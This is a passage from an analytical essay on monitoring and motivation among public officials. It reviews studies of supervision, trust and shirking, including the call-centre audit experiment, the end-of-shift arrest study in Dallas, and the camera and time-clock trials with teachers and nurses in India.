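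The survey of social workers and their supervisors is consistent with this. Social workers' trust in their supervisors depended heavily on whether the supervisors had opportunities to spend time with them and train them. Feeling that their supervisor protected them from outside interference also strongly predicted trust. Social workers who trusted their supervisors felt they had more discretion and put in more effort. Privacy rules kept client data out of the study, so Brehm and Gates could not check whether the clients of trusting social workers were better off or more likely to reform.

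*Teaching, Tasks, and Trust* (2008), by Brehm and Gates, extended the argument to federal agencies and police departments. Employees who thought their training adequate understood the agency's mission more clearly. Those who felt well trained and supported were more likely to trust their supervisors than those who reported constant monitoring and a strict hierarchy. Employees who trusted their supervisors said they worked harder and longer and were less likely to break rules. Trusted supervisors also had more influence over how employees divided their time.

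This is a considerable change from Brehm and Gates's 1994 article, in which compliance depended mostly on what subordinates brought to the job. In their 2008 work, supervisors taught subordinates what the mission was and defended them against politicians and the press, and Brehm and Gates reported that both made a difference. Punishment still explains little in the later work, but the supervisor explains much more, which makes their findings a good deal closer to Johnson's.

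An obvious weakness of the survey evidence is that the same employees reported both how much they trusted their supervisors and how hard they worked. Someone who is happy with her job is likely to answer both questions favourably, and someone who resents her boss may describe ordinary supervision as constant monitoring. Hard work could also lead to trust, since supervisors tend to leave their best people alone and defend them when there is trouble.

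The political scientist Gary Miller explains the link between light supervision and hard work as a bargain rather than a result of intrinsic motivation. In his chapter, which Kramer and Cook also summarise, supervisors offer leniency in exchange for voluntary effort. A supervisor who sees effort fall can tighten monitoring, and a worker who feels over-monitored can "work to rule", doing the minimum the regulations require. Neither carries out the threat as long as the other keeps to the bargain.

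An office that runs on this bargain would look very much like one that runs on trust. There would be little monitoring, no punishment and plenty of effort, and the staff would probably speak well of their supervisor. Yet they would be working hard partly because they feared closer control. Brehm and Gates's finding that trusted supervisors get more effort is compatible with both explanations, so we can't tell from it how hard the staff would work if nobody could tighten supervision.

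### When less control helps

If officials mostly want to do the job, removing controls should do little harm and might even help. In *Controlling Federal Agencies*, Langbein (2008) tested a version of this idea on US federal employees. She related how much discretion they had and how productive they said they were to the presence of political appointees in their agencies.

Political appointees were associated with less discretion for employees and lower productivity. When Congress gives an agency more freedom, the White House sometimes responds by adding political appointees, so employees don't necessarily gain discretion. How delegation by Congress affected employees depended on features of the agency, such as how technical its work was.

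Langbein's most useful result is that the employees who liked their work more than their pay used discretion to become more productive, while those who preferred their pay used it to become less productive. Brehm and Gates had asked whether disposition or supervision matters more, but in Langbein's results the effect of control depends on the employee's disposition.

An interaction like this can hide the effects of supervision. Suppose that looser supervision raises output by 10 per cent for half of an agency's employees and lowers it by 10 per cent for the other half. Average output doesn't change, so a study of the average would find that supervision makes no difference, even though it changes everyone's behaviour. This could explain some of the weak effects of supervision in this literature, though nobody has shown that it explains the weak effects that Brehm and Gates found.

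Langbein's measures may be misleading. Her measure of productivity is employees' own ratings of the quantity and quality of their work, and people who like their jobs may rate themselves more generously. Her measure of motivation compares how employees feel about their work with how they feel about their pay, so an employee who is lukewarm about her work but furious about her pay would count as liking her work more.

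As at the EPA, the finding about appointees also depends on which principal is judging. Staff who dislike a president's changes may report being less productive when, from his point of view, they have stopped producing something he didn't want. Presidents may also send more appointees to agencies that were already performing badly. Langbein's estimates don't rule this out, because she took the number of appointees as given, at least in the short run.

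Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, argued for studying individual officials instead of treating an agency as a single actor. They argued that the mechanisms are clearer and easier to verify at that level, while studying the agency as a whole can hide its internal conflicts. If half the staff work hard for a policy and half work hard against it, the agency may look idle from outside. Brehm and Gates acknowledged that researchers who take their approach still have to work out how the relationships between supervisors and subordinates add up to an agency's performance.

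## How to tell fear of sanctions from internal motives

Brehm and Gates's estimates come from officials who were all working under some supervision, so it is hard to know what the same people would do without it. An official works if the expected penalty and her own motivation together at least match the burden of the effort (*p* × *L* + *m* ≥ *c*). Seeing her work shows only that the sum is large enough, so an observer can't tell a frightened official who doesn't care about the job from a devoted one with nothing to fear.

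In a hypothetical office of 100 clerks, 70 always do their work and the other 30 work only when someone audits them. The supervisor audits steadily, so all 100 work and he never has to punish anyone. A researcher would find full output, no sanctions, and no link between supervision and effort, since neither ever changes. She might wrongly conclude that all the clerks are conscientious and the audits are a waste of money. If the office ended the audits, 30 clerks would stop working.

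She would have found the same records if all 100 clerks were conscientious or if none were. But the clerks would have kept complying after the audits ended only if they were conscientious. A longer study wouldn't have helped, because even ten years of records would look the same in both cases if the audits stayed steady.

### When nobody has to carry out the threat

Political scientists faced this problem when they asked whether Congress controls regulatory agencies. Many thought it didn't, because oversight hearings were rare, committees gave little attention to appointments and budgets, and members often knew little about what agencies did. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested this view against the possibility that Congress controlled the agencies despite these signs.

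*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* had explained a year earlier why hearings can be rare whether Congress controls an agency or the agency is independent. Hearings take up a lot of Congress's time, and their main use is to punish agencies that stray from what Congress wants. Agency leaders who expect punishment avoid provoking it, so the more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to hold a hearing.

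To choose between the two views, Weingast and Moran used changes in the membership of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. They measured the senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses.

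After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating then fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. That year senators attacked the FTC's activism in public hearings, and Congress later halted the agency's most controversial investigations and a proposed rule on children's advertising. Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had done what its old overseers wanted and was still finishing that work when new ones arrived, while most observers thought it had run out of control.

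This is decent evidence that the agency's work followed the subcommittee's wishes, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation the agency was enforcing. He presumably pursued consumer cases because he believed in them. Senators who get like-minded people appointed can get the policies they want without threatening anyone. Public concern about consumer protection may also have influenced both the senators and the agency.

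The events of 1977 to 1979 are slight evidence against fear as the main motive, since an agency that mainly feared its overseers would have changed course before the hearings. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. Their caseload estimates stop in 1976, just before the clash that would have been the best test. The estimates may also be unreliable. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, an anonymous set of student notes, mentions serious problems with the statistics, which Weingast and Moran later reworked with a colleague.

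According to another set of student notes, Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe made the more basic objection that the theory shows how Congress could control agencies, but not that it does. An absence of sanctions is as consistent with an agency's independence as with control by Congress. Similarly, an official's clean disciplinary record doesn't show whether she is devoted or afraid.

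### How ordinary data mislead

Supervision varies somewhat in practice, so researchers can compare offices that have more and less of it. But supervisors don't choose at random whom to watch. Suppose one office has 90 clerks who always work and 10 who work only when someone audits them, while a second office has 50 of each. The supervisor sends his only auditor to the second office because it has more reluctant clerks, and she gets 30 of them working. That office now has 80 clerks at work, and the unaudited one has 90. A researcher who simply compared the two offices would conclude that the audit reduced the number of clerks working by 10, when it raised that number by 30.

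The bias can also go the other way. A well-run agency may have both good inspectors and good staff, and its inspectors will then get credit for work the staff would have done anyway.

Supervision may also vary too little for a study to detect its effect. If the thirty reluctant clerks in the original office start shirking only when the chance of an audit drops below 5 per cent, a study of offices that audit between 10 and 25 per cent of files will find no effect, however many offices it covers. Similarly, where civil-service rules keep penalties weak everywhere, as they did for most of the officials Brehm and Gates studied, researchers cannot observe how officials would respond to strong ones.

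Asking the clerks about their motives is unreliable because people overstate their diligence. The thirty clerks have good reason to say they would work without audits, and some may believe it because they have never had to work without them. This would not distort comparisons between clerks if they all exaggerated equally, but the clerk who most fears her supervisor may also be the most careful about what she writes on a questionnaire, so researchers could mistake her fear for devotion.

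### Changing the chance of detection in secret

A better approach is to change only one term of the inequality. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses an experiment that changed *p*, the chance of detection. An American company raised donations for non-profit organisations by telephone from 16 call centres. Its callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, and the company paid it before the money came in, so a caller could gain by inventing pledges. To discourage this, head office phoned back a sample of donors and deducted any bad pledges it found. Callers with unusually many suspicious pledges could eventually lose their jobs. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough.

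An employer who checks less can find less cheating even when people are cheating more. To avoid this, the company checked 25 per cent of pledges at four centres but told callers only some of the results, as if it had checked 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment. After eight weeks the company raised the apparent rate from zero to 10 per cent at one centre and lowered it to zero at another.

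Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number didn't work or the supposed donor denied making it. At the centre with no reported checks, the 39 callers in their sample produced 81 suspicious pledges in one week and 124 the next, after seeing that they had no deductions. Pledges that donors made and then regretted, which the company put down to bad luck, fell from 40 to 27 at the same centre. The callers therefore seem to have cheated more, rather than just had an unlucky week.

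The size of the effect depended on how far the audit rate fell. Across all 16 centres, there were about 2 suspicious pledges for every 100 good ones. Cutting the audit rate from 25 per cent to zero added about 3 per 100, while cutting it to 10 or 15 per cent added only about 0.2 in the simplest estimate. Someone who had studied only the company's usual range of audit rates would have concluded that audits hardly mattered.

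Many callers didn't respond at all. At the centre with no reported checks, 16 of the 39 produced more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. These counts don't show that 41 per cent were cheats and 59 per cent were honest, because in groups this small some people get worse in any week by chance. At the centre that kept reporting 10 per cent, as it had before the experiment, 9 of 27 callers also got worse, and at the 2 per cent centre only 4 of 40 did.

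Better evidence comes from comparing the same caller across weeks, using only the changes in audit rates that the company imposed. In this comparison, each suspicious pledge that the company did not disclose led to about 0.7 more suspicious pledges the following week. This supports the claim that some callers were responding to weaker monitoring, though it doesn't show exactly how many.

The callers who didn't respond are harder to interpret. The company told callers when it hired them that it would check their pledges, but never told them how many. They had to work out the rate from their deductions or by talking to colleagues. A caller who never invented pledges would have had few deductions anyway, so she could have believed for weeks that the checks continued. In an illustration by Nagin and colleagues, even a caller who invents four pledges a week has about a one in four chance of a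 week with no deductions when the audit rate is 10 per cent. Some of the callers who didn't respond may therefore have been honest because they still expected checks. The temptation was also fairly small, since one suspicious pledge in the week before the change was associated with about 41 dollars a month in extra pay, or 5 per cent.

A confidential survey gives some idea of what held callers back. Among callers with a below-average opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious pledge was associated with 1.60 more the next week, compared with 0.89 among those with a higher opinion. Callers who expected to struggle to find an equivalent job also reacted more strongly than the others, by 1.31 to 0.73. If fear of dismissal had been the main restraint, they should have reacted less.

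Nagin and colleagues suggest that people who thought well of the company felt worse about cheating it, but call the evidence for this indirect. Nobody assigned callers their opinions, so generally honest people may also tend to think well of employers. The threat of dismissal may also have mattered little only at this company, which paid about what many callers could have earned elsewhere, so that Shapiro and Stiglitz's *L* was small for nearly everyone.

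These were private employees in a high-turnover job who had little connection with the causes they raised money for. Welfare caseworkers probably have more reason to care about their work, so a larger share of them might do it unwatched. They are also harder to dismiss, so fear can explain less of their compliance. The experiment makes it likely that one workforce can contain both kinds of people, but its proportions are a poor guide to those among public officials.

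### Changing the cost of the work

Public agencies seldom let researchers switch off audits in secret, but *c*, the cost of effort, changes during an ordinary working day. Dallas police officers who make an arrest late in the day usually work overtime, which brings about 165 dollars in extra pay but takes a few hours of their evening. Some observers worried that officers would make weak late arrests for the overtime pay, a practice known as "collars for dollars".

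Chalfin and Gonçalves found that officers made fewer but better arrests late in their shifts, which points the other way. They compared officers working in the same district at the same time of day but at different points in overlapping shifts, so the officers faced roughly the same amount of crime. Arrests fell by about 30 per cent towards the end of a shift, and the share that led to a conviction rose by about 8 percentage points over the whole shift. A second job after the shift reduced late arrests by a further 4 to 9 per cent.

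Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the decline. Officers on nine- and ten-hour shifts also made fewer arrests as the end approached, even after Chalfin and Gonçalves controlled for hours already worked. An emergency call was also less likely to lead to an arrest by anyone if the officer who took it was near the end of his shift, so the decline wasn't just a result of officers getting fewer calls or handing arrests to colleagues.

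These officers skipped weak arrests rather than strong ones, which suggests that they cared whether the suspect was guilty. An officer who cared only about getting home would have no reason to make that distinction.

Because overtime and second jobs pay money, Chalfin and Gonçalves could use a model to estimate in dollars how much officers care about arresting the right people. They estimated that an officer values arresting a guilty person at about 4,000 dollars and avoiding the arrest of an innocent one at about 600. I trust the ranking more than the amounts.

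The estimate is based on second jobs that paid only about 120 to 225 dollars a shift, so both prices are extrapolations. Under the least favourable assumptions, they fall to about 1,500 and 100 dollars.

In the inequality, these prices are the values of *c* at which an officer gives up an arrest, so they measure *p* × *L* and *m* together. Chalfin and Gonçalves attribute most of the total to what they call professional motivation, because these officers are promoted by exam and paid by rank and experience. But their term covers colleagues' expectations as well as the officer's own wish to do the job properly, and they acknowledge that supervisors may reward productive officers with other overtime. An officer may also avoid a weak arrest because it could bring a complaint. Nobody varied the oversight of these officers, so the study can't show what they would do without it.

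### What the designs leave open

Neither study shows what happens after a long period without oversight. No call centre spent more than eight weeks at zero, and the callers had been told to expect checks. The seventy conscientious clerks might go on working for years, or they might gradually give up as they watched the other thirty go unpunished. If one in twenty of them gave up each year, only 42 would still be working after ten years. During a 14-week experiment, about one would give up, too few to notice. Finer's claim that a sense of duty decays under slack political control is about the long run, so a short experiment can't refute it.

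The table also includes two other designs. One is open monitoring, in which workers know that *p* has changed, as in a trial that used cameras to check on teachers. The other uses trials that separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of incentives on effort.

| Design | What it varies | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing offices as they are | Whatever happens to differ between them | Whether supervision and effort go together | Whether supervision changed effort or supervisors chose whom to watch |
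| Secret changes in audits (Nagin and colleagues) | The chance of detection, *p* | Whether some people shirk more when monitoring weakens | Whether the others are conscientious or haven't noticed, and whether their motives would survive years without oversight |
| Open monitoring, as with the teachers' cameras | *p*, and sometimes the penalty or reward as well | The combined effect on effort | How people would behave if the monitoring later stopped |
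| End-of-shift arrests (Chalfin and Gonçalves) | The cost of effort, *c* | How officers weigh arrests against pay and private time | How much of that weight is their own motivation, and whether it would last without oversight |
| Trials that separate recruitment from effort | Who takes the job, and so *m* | Whether different recruits work differently under the same conditions | Whether the difference would last through years in the job without oversight |

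## Experiments that monitored absent teachers and health workers

Attendance is one of the easiest things for a superior to check. In India, where many teachers and nurses don't come to work, researchers have worked with a charity and with state governments to test monitoring in randomly chosen schools and clinics. Unlike in the call-centre experiment, the staff knew that someone had started to record their attendance and, in most cases, that they were supposed to be penalised for absence.

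### Cameras in one-teacher schools

The charity Seva Mandir runs about 150 schools in the villages of Udaipur, a remote district of Rajasthan. Each has about 20 children and a single teacher from the local community, so the school is shut when the teacher is absent. Seva Mandir scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them. Even so, visitors who came unannounced in August 2003 found 44 per cent of the teachers missing.

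*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment in which Seva Mandir gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a date and time that the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

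Teachers in 56 comparison schools went on earning a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about 23 dollars. In the camera schools, a teacher with *d* valid days in a month earned, in rupees,

500 + 50 × max(0, *d* − 10)

Teachers were guaranteed 500 rupees a month and earned another 50 for each day they attended after the tenth. Holidays and training days, about three a month, automatically counted as days attended.

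Suppose a month has 25 paid days, three of which count automatically. A teacher who works 13 of the other 22, about the average in the comparison schools, has 16 valid days and earns 800 rupees. If she works 17, about the average in the camera schools, she has 20 valid days and earns 1,000 rupees, the old salary. Seva Mandir got about four more days of teaching a month for roughly the same wage bill, though it also had to pay for the cameras.

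A separate team visited every school unannounced about once a month and didn't share its findings with Seva Mandir. Over 30 months, it found 21 per cent of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the comparison schools. Almost a quarter of teachers in the comparison schools were absent on more than half of the visits, but no teacher in the camera schools was absent that often.

The researchers had both a visit and the camera record for 1,337 days, and the teacher had cheated by leaving between two valid photographs in only 4 per cent of these cases.

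The children got about 30 per cent more teaching. After a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. By February 2006, 26 per cent of them had moved on to a government school, compared with 16 per cent in the comparison schools. To move, children had to show that they could keep up.

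The effect was smaller but still present when the researchers monitored the schools again from September 2006 to September 2007. Teacher attendance was 72 per cent in schools with cameras and 61 per cent in those without, a gap about half the original size. Few experiments on officials' effort have followed anyone for four years. Seva Mandir never removed the cameras, so we don't know whether the teachers would have kept attending more often without them.

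### The camera or the money

Seva Mandir now knew about every absence, and these teachers also lost 50 rupees for most absences. Duflo and Hanna (2005) first reported the experiment as *Monitoring Works*. The title later became *Incentives Work*, and two analyses support this shift in emphasis from monitoring to money.

One test relies on the count of valid days going back to zero each month. A teacher who falls ill may have only five valid days after 20 of the month's 25. Even if she works all five remaining days, she will reach only ten and earn the same 500 rupees as if she had stayed at home. The camera still records her absence, but she has no financial reason to come until the next month starts, when each day she works brings her closer to the bonus again.

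Teachers who ended a month without working enough days to earn the bonus were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one. Teachers who had earned the bonus showed no such increase. Fear of being dismissed for a low monthly total is an unlikely explanation, because it should have been strongest among teachers who had worked very few days, and they were the ones staying home at the end of the month.

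The jump shows that money mattered. To find out whether the cameras also mattered, Duflo and colleagues modeled how a teacher decides each morning whether to work. She compares the value of a day off with what a day's work would add to her expected pay at the end of the month. The value of a day off varies by day and by teacher, and it is what remains after subtracting any satisfaction she gets from teaching and any scolding she expects for staying away.

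They estimated the model using only the camera schools, then set the bonus to zero to predict attendance for teachers with a camera and a flat salary, a combination nobody tried. The comparison teachers had a flat salary and no camera. If being photographed made teachers come to work, the predicted attendance should be higher than theirs.

The best-fitting version of the model predicts that teachers offered the bonus would have worked 12.9 days a month without it, the same as the comparison teachers. On this estimate, the bonus explains the whole difference between the two groups.

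The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because Duflo and colleagues tried eight versions of their model. Four predict between one and seven days, which is plainly too low. Three others, which they prefer, predict between 9.8 and 11.3 days, which is also too low. But none of the eight predicts that teachers with a camera and no bonus would work more than teachers with neither, so none supports the idea that watching alone raised attendance.

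Seva Mandir later changed the pay formula, which allowed another test of the model. From December 2006, teachers earned 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 for each day after that. Attendance rose from 17.16 to 17.39 days, while the four preferred versions of the model had predicted between 17.8 and 20.2. Duflo and colleagues count this as a success for the model. The predicted direction was correct, but the model seems to overestimate how much teachers respond to a better offer.

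The shirking condition, *p* × *L* + *m* ≥ *c*, explains why a camera might do nothing by itself. A camera raises *p*, the chance of detection, almost to 1. But Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the evaluation, even though some teachers missed nearly whole months, so *L*, the penalty for absence, was probably close to zero without the bonus. The pay formula, which Seva Mandir applied every time, raised *L* to at least 50 rupees, about a day's wage, for most absences.

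### The nurses' time clocks

Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same district. A 2002–2003 survey had found that Udaipur's rural health posts, staffed by nurse-midwives, were closed 56 per cent of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the charity installed time clocks in randomly chosen posts and passed the records to the health administration, which was responsible for penalties.

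Most posts in the trial had one nurse, whom the clock monitored only on Mondays, when she had to stamp a register three times during the day. If she missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, she was to lose pay for each absence, and if she did so again in another month, she was to be suspended. These rules were lenient, since in a month with four Mondays she could miss two without penalty.

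At first, monitoring the nurses worked about as well as the cameras. From May to October 2006, visitors found the monitored nurses present on 59 per cent of Mondays and the comparison nurses on 30 per cent. The comparison figure comes from few visits, so the true effect may have been much smaller or larger. From November to June, both groups were present on 43 per cent of Mondays. By July 2007 the monitored nurses were at work on about a quarter of Mondays, less often than the comparison nurses.

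The official records didn't show this collapse. As the nurses' presence fell, the number of recorded absences stayed about the same, and the number of "exempt days" grew. A nurse could claim an exemption for a meeting or for work in the villages, and her supervisors at the local health centre were supposed to check the claim. Nurses reported more fieldwork, such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could easily verify, but the number of official meetings hadn't risen. Some nurses also claimed exemptions for recruiting people for sterilisation, which the head of the district health administration had already ruled out as an excuse.

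Some nurses resisted more directly. A nurse didn't have to stamp the register while her clock was broken, and Seva Mandir found several clocks that looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Nurses had told the charity that they would break the clocks. This is sabotage in both the ordinary sense and Brehm and Gates's.

The supervisors mattered more than the broken clocks because they could have refused the exemptions. Banerjee and colleagues think the supervisors had little reason to do so. The head of the district had proposed penalising nurses, and the health officials couldn't easily refuse, but they had to face the nurses' complaints. Approving exemptions satisfied the nurses and kept the scheme formally in place. Since everyone was following the rules, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anybody.

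Patients didn't press for better attendance either. The number of patients didn't rise when nurses came to work more often, and visitors found on average less than one patient at an open post. Most people in the area had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers. Banerjee and colleagues add that a nurse who sits all day in an empty clinic may feel justified in resisting an order to be there.

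Drawing on this trial, *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, from the research centre J-PAL, warns that supervisors will quickly undermine such a scheme if they have any discretion over how to apply it. The contrast with the schools gives this some support, since a formula set teachers' pay from the photographs. But a rule with no exceptions would cut a nurse's pay for doing her job when she vaccinates children in a distant village. A teacher in a one-room school has no such legitimate reason to be elsewhere on a school day. To allow exceptions for nurses, someone has to judge which trips are real, and that person can judge dishonestly.

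### Fingerprints in Karnataka

The government of Karnataka, in southern India, wanted to use fingerprint readers to enforce attendance rules at its primary health centres. The rules had existed for decades, but hardly anyone followed them. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) reports a trial in 322 centres, with 140 of them chosen at random to receive the readers. Before the trial began, doctors were present on only 36 per cent of surprise visits.

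The plan was to deduct unexplained absences from each person's leave, which staff valued because they could exchange unused days for cash, but the government never did this. When it found that someone had missed too many days, it had to send a memo and wait for an explanation. The sub-district health officer could then reject the explanation and take away days of casual leave, which expire each year anyway. To deduct the more valuable leave, he had to write again, wait for another reply, and send a recommendation to a director in the state capital, who would forward it to a different department. If each of four such steps goes ahead 70 per cent of the time, only 24 per cent of cases reach the end.

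The officers made no real effort to start enforcing attendance. They approved almost every request for an exemption, and when the researchers asked them to rank the centres under them from best to worst, the rankings had no relation to attendance. Senior officials held video conferences to urge better enforcement, but attendance didn't change.

Yet the readers raised attendance among nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists by 7 percentage points, from a base of 40 per cent. Doctors' attendance rose by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no change.

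| Staff | What followed a recorded absence | Change in attendance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers in Seva Mandir's schools | Loss of 50 rupees a day, by formula | +21 |
| Nurses in Udaipur, first six months | Some pay cuts for the worst absentees | +28 |
| The same nurses, next eight months | Very few penalties, many exemptions | About 0 |
| Nurses, technicians and pharmacists in Karnataka | No leave deducted | +7 |
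| Doctors in Karnataka | No leave deducted | About 0 |

The 7-point gain counts against concluding from the cameras that watching alone does nothing. Perhaps the Karnataka nurses expected the government to carry out its threat, at least for a while. The gain shrank towards the end of the trial, when the officials behind it had moved on, but the data are too noisy to show that this was a real decline.

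Dhaliwal and Hanna think stigma may also have played a part. Sub-district officers told them they expected nurses to be present 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16, so the same record of absences could fall short of expectations for a nurse but not for a doctor. The nurses also seem to have added their extra hours mostly when a doctor was there to notice. Under either explanation, they were responding to their superiors, so the result isn't evidence that they wanted to do the job more.

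The extra attendance may have helped patients. In the areas with fingerprint readers, about 13 per cent of mothers reported a baby of low birth weight, compared with 18 per cent elsewhere. That difference is only weakly significant and relies on the memories of about 780 mothers. Mothers in the monitored areas also paid more for their deliveries and knew less about the benefits the state owed them, which made Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff were compensating themselves for the longer hours.

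### The people who have to enforce the rule

In all these schemes, a machine records the absence and a person decides whether to punish it. If *f* is the chance that a recorded absence leads to the penalty, the expected penalty is *p* × *f* × *L*. Better technology raises *p*, but a reluctant supervisor can cancel the gain by lowering *f*. Suppose a supervisor who relies on occasional visits detects one absence in 20 and punishes half of those he detects. An absent nurse then has a 2.5 per cent chance of a penalty. If a clock detects every absence but the supervisor punishes only one in 40, her chance is still 2.5 per cent.

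The supervisor's own superiors have the same difficulty monitoring him that he has monitoring the nurse. They can see that he approved 30 exemptions, but not whether the nurses were out vaccinating children. They could send someone to check, but that person would also need a reason to be honest. Someone in the chain has to want the rule to work and be willing to put effort into it. At Seva Mandir, the managers who wanted the schools open also controlled the pay, but in Udaipur's health administration, the person who wanted the nurses at work was two levels above the people who could excuse them.

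In a trial in the Pakistani province of Punjab, the provincial government used smartphones to monitor the inspectors who check on public clinics. The trial covered 850 clinics in 35 districts, according to J-PAL's *Using a Technology-Based Solution to Reduce Public Health Worker Absenteeism in Pakistan*. In *Personalities and Public Sector Performance*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2015) gave officials at three levels questionnaires that measured public service motivation and the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes conscientiousness.

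Doctors with higher scores came to work more and falsified inspection reports less. Inspectors with higher scores responded more to the new monitoring. When a report showed a clinic performing badly, senior officials with higher Big Five scores were more likely to improve its staff's attendance. If this holds elsewhere, *f* depends partly on the enforcer's character.

The result for inspectors fits the shirking condition, under which monitoring can matter more for people who care about the job. Suppose an inspection trip takes 10 units of effort, and the smartphones raise the expected penalty for skipping it from 1 to 4. An inspector who puts a value of 7 on doing the job properly now makes the trip, because her total rises from 8 to 11. One who values it at 2 still stays at home, because her total rises only from 3 to 6. As in the office with 20 caseworkers, a weak penalty changes the behavior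 only of people who were already close to complying. In the published version of the study, Callen and colleagues (2025) treat better people and better incentives as complements, meaning that each makes the other more effective.

The trial did not randomise officials' personalities, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised part. Senior officials with high scores may, for example, have worked in districts where it was easier to get doctors to attend. People can also present themselves as more conscientious than they are.

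Superiors may also have good reasons not to enforce a rule. A fifth of the Karnataka health centres had a vacant post for a doctor, and private hospitals paid better. An official who cared a great deal about rural patients might decide that a doctor who comes ten days a month is better than none, and choose not to penalise him. The fear of losing staff had some basis, since doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and fewer nurses, technicians and pharmacists joined those centres during the trial. The government decided not to extend the scheme, and senior officials said that nobody at any level was able or willing to enforce the penalties.

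Governments can sometimes monitor their own staff successfully. In Telangana, another Indian state, the government was distributing cheques to farmers through local agricultural officers. The state's commissioner of agriculture told about a quarter of the 498 officers, by video conference and then by letter, that a call centre would phone at least 100 of each officer's farmers to ask whether and when their cheques had arrived. The officers' superiors would see the results. Farmers in those officers' areas became more likely to receive their money, and to receive it in time for planting. The gain was largest for farmers with the least land.

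Here the person at the top had announced the monitoring himself. A farmer knows whether he has received a cheque and, unlike the supervisors in Udaipur, has no reason to cover for the officer. Because the callers contacted farmers without waiting for complaints, they could reach people who would never have complained.

### Why the American surveys can also be right

Brehm and Gates found that supervisors' power to punish explained little about how hard American officials worked, whereas in the camera trial a fine of about a day's wage cut absence in half. The two findings come from very different ranges of *p* and *L*. American supervisors could see little of their subordinates' work and could punish only lightly, while Seva Mandir detected nearly every absence and docked a day's pay for most of them.

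The trials with weak penalties look much more like the American results. Once supervisors in Udaipur stopped punishing absence, the time clocks made no difference. In Karnataka, where recorded absences did not lead to leave deductions, the fingerprint readers had a modest effect on nurses and none on doctors. In Punjab, where the inspectors' dispositions predicted how they responded, the results are close to what Brehm and Gates argued in 1994.

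The gain from monitoring also depends on how many staff were absent to begin with. A scheme that halves absence raises attendance by 21 percentage points where 42 per cent of staff are missing, but by only 2 where 4 per cent are. Observers who rode with American police officers studied what officers did once they had come to work, which a time clock doesn't record.

Teachers in the Indian schools would also have worked most of their days without the bonus. Those on a flat salary worked about 13 days a month, roughly three-quarters of the 17 or so that teachers in the camera schools worked with the bonus. Some of those 13 days may reflect fear of a scolding, since Duflo and colleagues' model can't separate that from the wish to teach. But no teacher in either group was losing a job over absence, and fear of a scolding alone is unlikely to explain all 13 days.

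None of this shows that American officials would respond to strong penalties as the teachers did. The teachers worked for a charity on low pay and yearly contracts, without the protections of a civil servant. The Dallas arrest figures make it likely that American officers would respond to some extent, but nobody has tested this in an experiment.

Monitoring these teachers was also easy, because getting to school was most of the burden of their job. When visitors found a school open, teachers with cameras were as likely as the others to be in the classroom, using the blackboard and talking to the children, although their pay did not depend on it. These are crude measures of teaching, but in interviews the teachers said that they followed an established routine and spent little time preparing, and many said they liked helping disadvantaged children learn. One decided what to teach while walking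 to school. Duflo and colleagues conclude that once a teacher had made the journey, teaching took little extra effort. Our caseworker's job is different, because most of the effort comes after she gets to her office.

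## When closer control lowers performance

Suppose the caseworker's supervisor starts counting how many files she closes each week. She may close more of them by checking each one less carefully. Economists call this shift of effort toward the measured part of the job a multitasking problem. The counting may also annoy her so much that she no longer wants to do the job well, which is called crowding out. Or the supervisor may give her a fixed checklist, and she may spend an hour on forms for a claim that she knows one phone call would settle. She then works as hard and cares as much as before, but has lost the discretion to use what she knows.

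The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Measuring her accuracy as well as her speed could solve a multitasking problem, but if she already resents being measured, it would give her more to resent. Neither measurement nor praise helps an official who has to follow a bad checklist.

### Effort moves to what the supervisor counts

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory of multitasking in their 1991 article *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An hour spent on one task isn't available for another, so a reward for one task gives the agent a reason to spend less time on the others.

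In an invented example, a caseworker closes 40 files in a 40-hour week. She spends half an hour on each interview and half an hour checking the facts, and she decides 90 per cent of the claims correctly. Her supervisor then sets a target of 50 files. She now has 48 minutes for each, and since she can't shorten the interviews, she cuts the checks to 18 minutes. If her accuracy falls to 70 per cent, the office's statistics will show 25 per cent more files closed, but she will make 35 correct decisions a week instead of 36, and 15 wrong ones instead of 4.

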